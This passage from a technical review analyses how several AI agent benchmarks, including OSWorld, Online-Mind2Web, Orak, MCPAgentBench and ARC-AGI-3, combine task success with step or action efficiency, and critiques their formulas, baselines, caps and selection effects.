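| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 1.9× | 1.2× | 1.6× | 84.6% | 16.4% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.6× | 89.0% | 26.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.7× | 91.2% | 28.4% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 3.3× | 2.1× | 2.7× | 73.5% | 11.9% |

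The overall ratios run from 1.4 to 2.7, the same range as in the 2025 version of OSWorld-Human, and Cristescu and colleagues present their results as agreeing with it. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because OSWorld-Human compares agents with the shortest solutions two annotators could find, while UI-CUBE compares them with what people actually did. Those people had never used the software before and completed only 61.2% of the complex tasks. Their step counts probably include a lot of searching, which makes the agents look more efficient by comparison.

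Cristescu and colleagues also don't specify whether the ratios include failed runs. This could matter a lot on the complex tasks, because every agent failed more than 70% of them at this resolution. If failed runs count, an agent lowers its ratio by giving up early. The agent with the lowest overall ratio completed less than half as many complex tasks as the one with GPT-5.

*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, reports the share of tasks that an agent passes without exceeding the human step count, rather than an average of ratios. In one harness, Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of the tasks but only 56.1% within the human count, even though each step could contain up to four actions. This measure is easy to understand, but a run that goes one step over the human count is scored the same as one that takes nine times as many steps as the human.

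In the same tests, the agents' median step count equaled the human one when the screen was presented to the model in either of the two most efficient formats. But even the fastest combination of model and screen format took 3.7 times as long as people did.

### OSWorld in late 2026

The 16 agents in the OSWorld-Human results all date from 2025 or earlier, and success rates on OSWorld have since more than doubled. On August 7, 2026, Yutori, which reproduces the official results, listed an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed first, with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 had 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 had 83.4%. In the original study by Xie and colleagues, people completed 72.36% of the tasks.

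In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers repaired faulty tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, so older success rates are not strictly comparable with newer ones. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, the best performer on WES, has a success rate of 45.8% on the repaired version. The first version of OSWorld-Human came out before the repair, so its human solutions may need rewriting where the tasks changed.

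Current step counts are harder to find. The official results list each agent's step budget but not the number of steps it used, so nobody can calculate WES from them. In April 2026, Wei and colleagues reported both success and average steps for four models on OSWorld:

| Model | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.1% | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | 25.4 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 43.3% | 30.9 |
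| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.8% | 23.6 |

The human solutions average between 4.6 and 13.6 single actions, depending on the application. These models seem to take at least twice as many steps on average, but their averages include failed runs, which are much longer than successful ones. If EvoCUA-8B's failed runs on OSWorld were 2.8 times as long as its successful ones, its successes averaged about 15 steps and its failures about 43. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL-8B gives about 12 steps for successes and 29 for failures. When these small models succeed, they may be fairly close to the human count, although they probably succeed mostly on the shorter tasks.

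Agents can also complete most tasks while doing some of the intermediate work poorly. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld. The judges also identified actions that served no subgoal, which a total step count doesn't distinguish from useful ones.

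WES would be a less reliable measure of better agents than it was of the 2025 agents. Many agents now write code as well as click. Terminal commands made up about a quarter of the agents' actions in *OSWorld 2.0*, and the leading agent on the original benchmark can also run code. Since WES+ has no cap, a few runs that use short scripts could offset many inefficient ones.

The failure multiplier would also depend on very few runs. An agent with 90.2% success fails only about 35 tasks, probably hard ones that take it many steps. If an agent completed 90% of the tasks with an average efficiency of 0.7, and its failures averaged 80 steps out of a budget of 100, its WES would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 12.6%. That is lower than the 15.6% of the 2025 agent that completed 41.4% of the tasks.

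## Online-Mind2Web, Orak and MCPAgentBench: three other ways to combine success and steps

WES multiplies success by efficiency to give a single score. Three other benchmarks from 2025 avoid this multiplication. Online-Mind2Web reports efficiency beside the success rate, Orak adds the two together when scoring its courtroom game, and MCPAgentBench gives its efficiency score only to runs that match a reference solution exactly.

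### Online-Mind2Web: a separate ratio

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced Online-Mind2Web because they doubted the success rates of about 90% that developers reported on an older web benchmark, WebVoyager. They found that a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, such as listing used cars from certain model years by price, on 136 live websites. Agents start on a given site and may not use Google Search. Human annotators judged every run of six agents.

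The reference for each task is the number of steps a human annotator needed. The efficiency ratio is

E = (1/m) × Σ aᵢ / rᵢ

where the sum covers only the m tasks that the agent completed. This is step efficiency turned upside down, so 1 means the human pace and higher values are worse. A few very slow runs can dominate such an average, and because it has no cap, a run that beats the human count offsets a slow one.

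Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, had the highest success rate, 61.3%, and a ratio of 2.6. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3% of the tasks, and the other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. Xue and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.0 for agents other than Operator.

They explain the difference as a trade-off. Operator explored each site at length, taking up to 44 minutes on hard tasks, while the others tended to commit to one approach and get stuck if it failed. Some of Operator's extra steps clearly helped. Asked to list men's black blazers in size M, it clicked on blue by mistake, noticed, and corrected the filter. An agent that never checked would have taken fewer steps and failed, and the failure would not have changed its efficiency ratio.

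The step budgets also favored the other agents on this measure. Three of them had to stop after 25 steps and Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50, while Xue and colleagues give no limit for Operator, whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. On a task with a human count of 10, an agent with a 25-step budget cannot have a ratio above 2.5, because any run that needs more steps counts as a failure and is excluded from the average. The budgets may therefore explain some of the gap between 2.6 and 1.0.

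### The selection effect

The ratio covers only the tasks an agent completes, so two agents can be measured on different tasks. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks. Five have a reference of 4 steps, and both agents complete them in 4. The other five have a reference of 12. The first agent fails all of these, and the second completes each in 36 steps. The first agent's ratio is 1.0 and the second's is 2.0, which ranks the first agent higher even though the second matched it on the first five tasks and completed five more. A step-discounted score with k = 1 ranks the second agent higher, with 0.67 to the first agent's 0.50.

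Operator's successes on Online-Mind2Web included more medium and hard tasks than Agent-E's. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard lists Agent-E's success rates as 49.4% on easy tasks (up to 5 human steps), 26.6% on medium ones (6 to 10) and 6.8% on hard ones (11 or more), which works out to 41 easy, 38 medium and 5 hard tasks. Operator completed 69 easy tasks and 115 medium or hard ones. Its ratio therefore includes at least 72 medium or hard tasks that Agent-E failed, and nobody knows how many steps Agent-E would have needed to solve them.

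The bias can also work against the weaker agent. A wasted step changes the ratio more on a short task than on a long one, so an agent that solves only short tasks can look less efficient than it is. Either way, the comparison reflects both how efficiently an agent works and which tasks it can solve.

One remedy is to compare agents only on tasks that all of them solved, but few such tasks remain when there are many agents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which presents the tool-use benchmark TAE-Bench, compares models two at a time because only 18 of its 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models. Pairwise comparison keeps more of the data, but each pair is measured on a different set of tasks, so the results may not produce a consistent ranking. It also discards the tasks that only one of the two models solved, which are often the ones where persistence led to success.

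A surprising ranking isn't always due to selection. *AgentLens* (2026) graded the successful runs of eight coding models on how they worked, including how much they wasted and how well they tested their changes. GPT-4o was eighth by success rate but third by this grade. Solving only the easy tasks doesn't explain the difference, because the order of the models by grade was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved.

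Efficiency figures for weak agents also rest on very little data. *RideWay* (2026) ran 24 models three times on each of 58 tasks, and their success rates ranged from 2.3% to 87.4%. The weakest model therefore had only about 4 successful runs out of 174. *RideWay* does improve on a single ratio by counting excess tool calls separately from excess conversation turns. Some successful agents made many needless calls but added few extra turns, and others did the opposite.

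Including failed runs in the average wouldn't help, because it would reward agents for giving up early. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, instead plots the share of runs that solved all their tasks within b steps, for every value of b. Failures never raise this curve, and it ends at the plain success rate. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) suggests another multiplied score, a weighted product of accuracy and efficiency, to reduce what it calls "survivorship bias".

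Still, reporting separate numbers lets readers decide for themselves what matters, which a combined score can't do. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Gemini 3.8 Flash took a median of 166 steps per run and GPT-6 Astra took 33, but their median times were 40 and 36 minutes. A step discount would separate these models sharply, even though someone waiting for the result would barely notice the difference in time.

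The selection effect also shrinks as agents improve. In April 2026 Steel.dev listed the leading system on Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use Cloud, at 97.0%. If two agents each had that success rate, they would both complete at least 94% of the tasks, so their ratios would be almost directly comparable. But the benchmark's own leaderboard, which OSU NLP Group maintains, shows success rates by difficulty, and its description doesn't mention the ratio.

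### Are failed runs longer?

For Operator, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.7, failed runs on Online-Mind2Web took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. Xue and colleagues attribute this mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. Hard tasks both take longer and fail more often, so the difference doesn't by itself show that a long run is a sign of failure.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the two explanations using 9,374 runs of 19 coding agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failures were longer than its own successes, by 14% to 112%. They then compared successes and failures on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents had solved and others had not. In this comparison the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 63%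 of the tasks.

This second comparison is also confounded, because the runs on a given task come from different agents, and the better agents may be more thorough. Neither comparison shows whether taking more steps would have helped a particular agent on a particular task. But the reversal weakens the case for treating long failures as waste. An agent that seriously attempts hard tasks will have long failures, and a penalty like the one in WES would lower its score for them.

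### Orak: adding success and speed

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 12 video games, each with its own scoring rule. The rule for *Ace Attorney*, in which the player is a defense lawyer, is additive. The agent plays the first episode, which *Orak* divides into a quiz with three questions and three cross-examinations. To pass a cross-examination, it has to find the contradiction in a witness's testimony and present the evidence that exposes it.

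Each part has a weight w, an accuracy p and a speed s. The accuracy is the share of quiz questions answered correctly, or 1 or 0 for a cross-examination. The speed is the reference step count divided by the agent's step count. The score is

score = 70 × (Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ) + 30 × (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

so accuracy is worth up to 70 points and speed up to 30. A failed part enters the formula as 50 steps, the longest a part can last. The table shows how the points divide:

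| Part | Reference steps | Weight | Points for accuracy | Points for speed at reference pace | Points for speed at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 25 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Cross-examination 1 | 11 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 2.64 |
| Cross-examination 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Cross-examination 3 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Total | 43 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 5.22 |

The 50-step rule is essential here because an additive score rewards speed even when the agent fails. If an agent failed the first cross-examination after one step and the benchmark used its real step count, its speed would be 11/1 and it would earn 132 points on a scale meant to end at 100.

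Under the 50-step rule, an agent that fails every part still scores 5.2 points. Some published scores are lower. Llama-3.2-3B, with a harness that had it reflect and plan before acting, scored 3.8 in all three of its runs. The three failed cross-examinations alone are worth 3.7, so the quiz probably earned nothing for speed in those runs. Park and colleagues state the 50-step rule while describing the cross-examinations, and it may not apply to the quiz. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, averaged 1.3 with a standard deviation of 2.2, which is what two runs of 0 and one of 3.8 would produce. Park and colleagues report that the weakest models could not follow the required answer format and never advanced, and such runs may have received no points.

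The few points given for total failure hardly affect a ranking, but the additive rule also lets speed make up for failure, which is more serious. An agent that passes every part but takes 50 steps each time scores 75.2. An agent that fails the second cross-examination and does everything else at the reference pace scores 80.4. The additive rule therefore ranks the second agent higher, although outcome-based scoring of the whole episode would give it 0 and the first agent 1.

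On the other hand, the additive rule limits how much an agent can lose by being slow. Under a multiplied score with k = 1, an agent that took 50 steps for the second cross-examination, where the reference is 3, would get 6% of the credit. Under Orak's rule, it keeps all 14 points for accuracy and loses less than 6 for speed. This suits a designer who mostly cares whether the agent finds the contradiction. The 70/30 split, like the exponent k, is a choice about how much speed should count.

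These are the main results, each averaged over three runs:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.7 |
| People new to the game | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7 |

If the reference counts are true minimums, no run with a failed cross-examination can score above 80.4, so the top-scoring players probably passed all three. If they also answered every quiz question correctly, their points above 70 come from speed, which gives a weighted efficiency of 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.59 for the people and 0.51 for GPT-4o. A score between 75.2 and 80.4 could belong to a slow agent that passed everything or a fast one that failed a cross-examination, so readers would need the separate parts of the score to tell which.

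The harness affected the score as much as the model did. GPT-4o scored 49.9 when it chose its actions directly and 85.3 when the harness also had it reflect on its previous actions. Taking fewer steps can't explain the whole 35-point gain, because an agent that already passes everything in 50 steps per part can gain at most 24.8 points that way, so reflection must also have helped GPT-4o get more answers right.

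### MCPAgentBench: matching the reference exactly

*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for connecting models to other programs. It has 178 tasks built from everyday and professional requests, with simulated tools. In the main experiment, an agent sees 20 tools for each task, including the ones it needs and others that are irrelevant or easy to confuse with them. Each task has one reference solution, which gives the correct tool calls and their order.

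The benchmark has two scores. The Task Finish Score requires the agent's calls to be identical to those in the reference, including their parameters where only one value is correct, but ignores their order. The Task Efficiency Finish Score also requires the same serial and parallel structure. If the reference makes two calls in parallel, the agent must make them at the same time, and if it makes them in series, the agent must make one after the other. Both scores have the form

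score = Σ Mᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ

where Mᵢ is 1 if the run for task i matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and nᵢ is the number of calls in the reference. A task with four calls therefore counts four times as much as a task with one.

Neither score is outcome-based in the sense used so far, because the benchmark compares calls and never checks a final state. There is no gradual discount for extra steps either. Averaged over four runs, the results for four of the 11 models were:

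| Model | Finish score | Efficiency score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6 | 57.7 | 13.9 |
| o3 | 66.0 | 37.5 | 28.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 65.1 | 54.4 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 48.1 | 33.5 | 14.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that current models put finishing a task ahead of doing it efficiently. The results for tasks with exactly two calls suggest a narrower explanation. These are the figures for everyday tasks, with the finish score before the arrow and the efficiency score after it:

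| Model | Two calls in series | Two calls in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.3 → 51.3 | 93.8 → 93.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 92.5 → 75.0 | 77.5 → 76.3 |
| o3 | 80.0 → 80.0 | 85.0 → 0 |
| GPT-5 | 77.5 → 77.5 | 73.8 → 0 |

The OpenAI models made every call separately, which didn't lower their efficiency scores on the serial pairs but reduced them to 0 on the parallel ones. For o3, 85% of the parallel runs contained exactly the right calls, yet all of these scored 0 for efficiency because the second call came one turn late. The delay is a small inefficiency. Under the general formula with k = 1, a run with two turns instead of one scores 0.5 if each turn counts as a step, or 1 if each tool call does.

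The zeros may also have more to do with OpenAI's interface than with the models' planning. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *What models support parallel_tool_calls, and when to use it?*, one developer's test showed that o4-mini, which also scored 0 on the parallel pairs, rejects the setting that allows parallel calls. Another thread, *Reasoning models do not call functions in parallel?*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its reasoning models may make calls in series because some steps depend on earlier results, but the developer who started the thread had seen them do so even when the steps looked independent.

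Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, made calls in parallel wherever it could, and lost 35 points on the everyday serial pairs even though the calls themselves matched the reference. Whether this penalty is fair depends on the task. If the second call needs the result of the first, making both at once means guessing that result, which is poor practice even when the guess is correct. But if the second call doesn't need that result and the order has no other effect, the parallel version is just as valid and faster. The exact match treats both cases alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first of all 11 models on the benchmark's own measure of time efficiency, which divides the points from the efficiency score by the minutes taken.

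Exact matching can also reject good work before efficiency is considered. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table on Friday, and the reference is a single call to a booking tool. An agent that first checks whether the restaurant is open on Fridays fails both scores because of the extra call, even if it then makes the correct booking. The same happens to an agent that sends a wrong parameter, reads the error message and corrects itself. A step-discounted score would give either agent partial credit.

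Liu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by editing the tasks by hand until each had only one solution. This makes scoring cheap and repeatable, because no human judge or language model has to decide whether an unusual route is acceptable. The approach works best when a task needs one or two calls. In longer tasks, an agent has more chances to add a useful check or harmlessly change the order of its calls, so it is harder to justify accepting only one solution. TAE-Bench avoids this by checking which evidence an agent has gathered, so several routes can earn full credit.

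## ARC-AGI-3: the squared action-efficiency rule

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The AI researcher François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, designed the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Unlike agents in OSWorld or Online-Mind2Web, which receive a written task, the player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning.

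Nothing changes on the grid until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has levels that the player has to complete in order. The 25 public games have 6 to 10 levels each. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the ideas of earlier ones. In the game ls20, for instance, the player moves around a map to bring a symbol to a matching object, and has to transform the symbol along the way.

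Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The benchmark's measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), therefore compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. Actions spent exploring count the same as actions spent carrying out a plan. ARC Prize modeled RHAE on SPL, and like SPL, it gives no credit for a level that the agent doesn't complete.

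### From action counts to a score

The rules are in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. For each level the agent completes,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. This is the general formula with k = 2 and a slightly higher cap. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on up to the last level, n:

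game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level (= weight) | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 1.15 |
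| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 43.1%. The four completed levels have 10 of the 15 units of weight, which caps the game score at 66.7%. The cap has no effect here, but if the agent had earned the maximum on all four levels, it would have reduced the score from 76.7% to 66.7%.

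ARC Prize gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes pass the easy early ones by luck. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a trial competition that illustrates the problem. Scores used the plain ratio of human to agent actions, with no squaring and no mention of level weights. One entry completed a single level in 79 actions, crashed often, and scored 3.70%, while another completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Under the current weights, the first level of a six-level game is worth at most 1/21 of that game's score, or 4.8%, instead of 16.7% under equal weights.

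### What squaring does

ARC Prize added the squaring and the weights to its scoring software on March 9, 2026. Its reason was that the plain ratio is too generous to slow agents, since one that takes twice as many actions as a person still gets half the credit. This is how the two versions compare on a single level:

| Agent's actions relative to the human baseline | Plain ratio | Squared |
|---|---|---|
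| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1× | 91% | 83% |
| 1.5× | 67% | 44% |
| 2× | 50% | 25% |
| 5× | 20% | 4% |
| 10× | 10% | 1% |

Squaring widens the gap between agents at the top of the scale and narrows it at the bottom, so ARC Prize's argument that squaring separates near-human play more clearly from much slower play holds only at the top. The difference between two agents' squared scores equals the difference between their efficiencies multiplied by the sum of those efficiencies, so the gap widens only if the sum is greater than 1. Agents with efficiencies of 1 and 0.8 end up 36 points apart instead of 20, while agents with efficiencies of 0.2 and 0.1 end up 3 points apart instead of 10.

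*momom2's shortform* objects that the score is most informative only when an agent approaches human performance. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, where squaring makes differences hardest to see.

Squaring can also reverse the ranking of two agents when level scores are averaged. In a six-level game, an agent that completes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. An agent that matches the human number of actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 28.6%. Without squaring, the first agent would lead 50% to 28.6%. The reversal is defensible if the score is meant to measure learning speed, but it ranks an agent that worked out the whole game below one that solved only three of the six levels.

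A low score is therefore hard to interpret. On a six-level game, a score of about 5% can mean that an agent matched people on the first level and got no further, or finished the whole game with 4.5 times as many actions as people took. One commenter in the launch-day Hacker News thread, *ARC-AGI-3*, considered the score useless for this reason. Publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would remove the ambiguity.

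### Why each level has its own score

ARC Prize scores each level separately, instead of comparing total actions for the whole game, because levels vary greatly in length. In the game vc33, people take about 50 actions on the sixth level and fewer than 5 on the first. Being 10% slower on the sixth level adds about five actions, roughly as many as the entire first level takes, so a total would mostly reflect the long levels. Separate scores also show where an agent struggles, and they prevent it from making up for wasted actions on one level with savings on another.

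As with SPL on short paths, a small slip lowers the score more on a short level. One extra action reduces the level score to 69% if the baseline is 5 actions, but only to 96% if it is 50. The weights reduce this problem to the extent that the short levels come early.

The level weights also reduce the penalty for early exploration. An agent that takes three times the human number of actions on the first level of a six-level game loses 89% of that level's credit but only 4.2 points of its game score. The extra actions are worthwhile if the agent learns something from them that saves actions later. But later levels add new rules, so it can't learn everything on the first.

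### Thinking is free

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as a turn in which the agent submits a command, move or input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and "retries within the model itself" don't count. A model can draft and reject ten plans before it moves, and only the move counts as an action.

ARC Prize considered other resources, such as time, computing power and risk, and chose the action count to stand in for all of them. Counting actions gives people and machines a common unit and penalizes blind trial and error. In the Hacker News thread, Chollet confirmed that a model may use unlimited computing power and any number of tools between actions.

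An agent can benefit greatly from searching before it acts, because only moves played in the real game count. SARBLOH, the system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), writes Python programs that search for a sequence of moves, then plays the sequence they find. The search may test a huge number of moves without adding to the count. But it works only if the agent has understood the rules, and learning them takes actions, so this isn't quite a loophole. People also plan in their heads, although on a much smaller scale.

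Like step counts on OSWorld 2.0, action counts track cost only loosely. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports two runs that both scored 100% on the public games, with 6,641 and 6,626 actions. The first used Claude Opus 5 and cost $2,986, while the second used GPT-6.2 Sol and cost about $31. Such runs can be told apart only because ARC Prize's leaderboard shows cost on a separate axis.

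The definition is less clear about moves that have no effect. Under a literal reading, a click on an empty part of the grid would not count, because it doesn't affect the state of the game. Lehmann and colleagues instead count every action sent to the game toward the score. This is the safer assumption for anyone building an agent, and it better fits the aim of penalizing random clicking.

### Resets and undo moves

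Retries are exempt only when they happen inside the model, so restarting a level is not exempt. ARC Prize's scoring page lists "retries" without that qualification, which could easily mislead readers.

A player can restart a level with the RESET command, and must do so after losing. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) confirms that a reset counts as an action.

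The failed attempt before a reset lowers the score more than the reset itself. Lehmann and colleagues describe each action as "an irreversible expenditure", so the action count continues when the level restarts. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. An agent makes 30 moves, loses, resets, and then completes the level in 20. Its total is 51 actions, including the reset, so its level score is (20/51)², or 15%. It would score 100% if only the successful attempt counted.

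An undo also counts under the definition of an action. ARC Prize's *Execute simple action 7* describes it as a command that the agent submits to the game, and it changes the game's state. A wrong move followed by an undo therefore adds two actions. On a level with a baseline of 10, a run that otherwise matches the baseline takes 12 actions and scores (10/12)², or 69%. ARC Prize added the command because players in the 2025 trial wanted a way to step back. It saves them from replaying a level.

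Restarting an entire game would help an agent more than restarting a level, because the agent could replay the early levels with everything it had learned. The ordinary software allows this. According to ARC Prize's *Start or reset game instance*, RESET restarts the level if the player has acted since reaching it and otherwise restarts the game, so two resets in a row always produce a fresh game. In competition mode, which the prize contest requires, every reset restarts only the current level, and an agent can open each game only once. An update on April 17, 2026 fixed a bug that had allowed full restarts in that mode.

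It is less clear whether the human counts follow the same rule. People in ARC Prize's study could also reset a level at any time, and according to the technical report, some did so after reaching a solution "in order to improve efficiency". If the moves before a reset stayed in the count, resetting could only have made their results worse, and these participants may have misunderstood how ARC Prize would measure them. But if their counts restarted at zero, some baselines reflect a practiced second attempt, and agents face a harder standard than the rule suggests.

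### The cutoff at five times the human count

Testing one model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize therefore ends a run once the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores "negligible", because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. Chollet made the same argument on Hacker News.

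This is correct for the level where the agent stops, but the agent also scores zero on every later level. In a six-level game, an agent might match people on level 1, need six times as many actions as they do on level 2, and then understand the game well enough to match them on the other four. It would score 91% without the cutoff and 4.8% with it.

The cutoff would lower the agent's score even without such a sudden improvement, which may be rare. If the agent took three times the human number of actions on each of the last four levels, it would still lose about 10 points. If it continued at six times the human number, it would lose just under 3 points, which is more than any frontier model scored at launch.

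StochasticGoose, the agent that won the 2025 competition, spent nearly 350 moves at the start of the game vc33 clicking on things that did nothing. It then learned what it could click and began to use that knowledge. People complete the first level in fewer than five actions, so today's cutoff would have stopped StochasticGoose within 25 actions. ARC Prize could measure the cutoff's effect directly by running a few models with and without it.

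### How people played

The baselines come from a study ARC Prize ran at a testing center in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical report gives 486, with 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants were members of the public with no special training. Each received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

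People and models received the same information. ARC Prize told them which actions were available, but not that this was an ARC test. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen, so the results measure learning rather than practice. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed all its levels. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The private games are harder. ARC Prize excluded people who skipped quickly from game to game, which probably raised the completion rate.

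The baseline for a level comes only from the people who completed it. On the last level of bp35, it is based on the two best of the 14 players, not a typical one. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls this the median player, but the description in the scoring rules, "typical proficient human performance", is more accurate.

A commenter on Hacker News asked what an imaginary AI would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen human player in each game. The published results allow a partial answer. Exactly ten people played each of five public games, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each of them completed. The limit for unfinished games then gives the highest average score those ten people could have had, however efficiently they played:

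| Game | People who finished | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

The average over the five games is 67%. The real figure must be lower, because some of these people took more actions than the baseline. This is consistent with momom2's estimate, based on ARC Prize's charts, that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. A model that scores 60% could therefore be playing about as well as an average participant, even though the human baseline is set at 100%.

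### The April 2026 revision

At launch the baseline was stricter. It was the second-lowest action count among the people who had played the game, because ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid basing the standard on an exceptional run. The level score was capped at 100%. The Decoder's news report on the launch, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, cautioned that people and machines were not on the same scale.

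Critics on Hacker News objected that the second-best player of ten isn't an average human, and that squaring makes the difference worse. One post, copied from X, guessed that a median person would solve 60% of the puzzles and take 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, which would give a score of 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%. Chollet replied that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, that even the best of them took far more actions than necessary, and that most readers of the site would beat the baseline comfortably. Other commenters thought a test of general intelligence should have a demanding standard.

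ARC Prize changed the baseline and the cap on April 14, 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. The baseline became the upper-median player, meaning the middle player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. With four or five completions, this is the third-best player. The cap rose from 100% to 115%.

The baseline was changed because luck affected the second-best action count. On at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess ruled out the lowest action count however well they played afterward. The second-best count tended to come from someone who had guessed right. Squaring magnifies such errors, so a baseline that is 10% too low reduces an agent's level score by 19%.

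The new baseline makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed, because the upper median is still the second-best player. According to ARC Prize's figures, this applies to the last level of 5 of the 25 public games (bp35, g50t, ka59, sp80 and su15), and the last level always has the largest weight. The baselines are also least reliable on these levels, because one person's moves determine them.

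ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by about 0.5 points for both people and AI. That seems too small for people. For example, if the second-best player needed 24 actions and the median player 30, the median player's level score rises from 64% to 100%. The figure may be an average over the nearly one million user-submitted results, most of which were probably low. For models that scored below 1% at the time, half a point would have been a large change.

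### What the 115% cap allows

The higher cap addressed a different complaint, that some testers beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still scored below 100%. A level can now earn up to 115%, and the surplus can make up for a weak level. ARC Prize kept a cap so that one shortcut couldn't dominate the average, as it can in WES. Without a cap, a 2-action solution to a level that took people 20 actions would score 10,000%.

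The technical report is inconsistent about how the cap works. Its text puts the maximum level score at 115%, but its printed formula is

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

which applies the cap before squaring and allows a maximum of 1.3225, or 132.25%. The software appears to apply it afterward. ARC Prize's release notes for the software give the cap on a level's score as 115%, and the SARBLOH results agree, since 62% of the levels that system completed earned a maximum of 115%.

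If the cap is applied after squaring, an agent earns the maximum score by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, but it would need about 13% fewer under the printed formula, which caps before squaring. In the worked example, the printed formula would raise the first level's score from 1.15 to 1.32 and the game score from 43.1% to 44.2%.

The difference is larger for an agent that finishes the game. Suppose it earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. With the software's cap, it can take up to 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. Under the printed formula, it can take up to 68% more.

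The limit based on completed levels, which ARC Prize introduced in the same update, stops an agent from using this surplus to make up for levels it never finished. It also makes finishing the game unusually valuable. An agent with the maximum score on four of five levels is capped at 66.7%. If it then completes the fifth using five times as many actions as the human, that level scores 4%, but the game score rises to 78% because the surplus from the other levels now counts.

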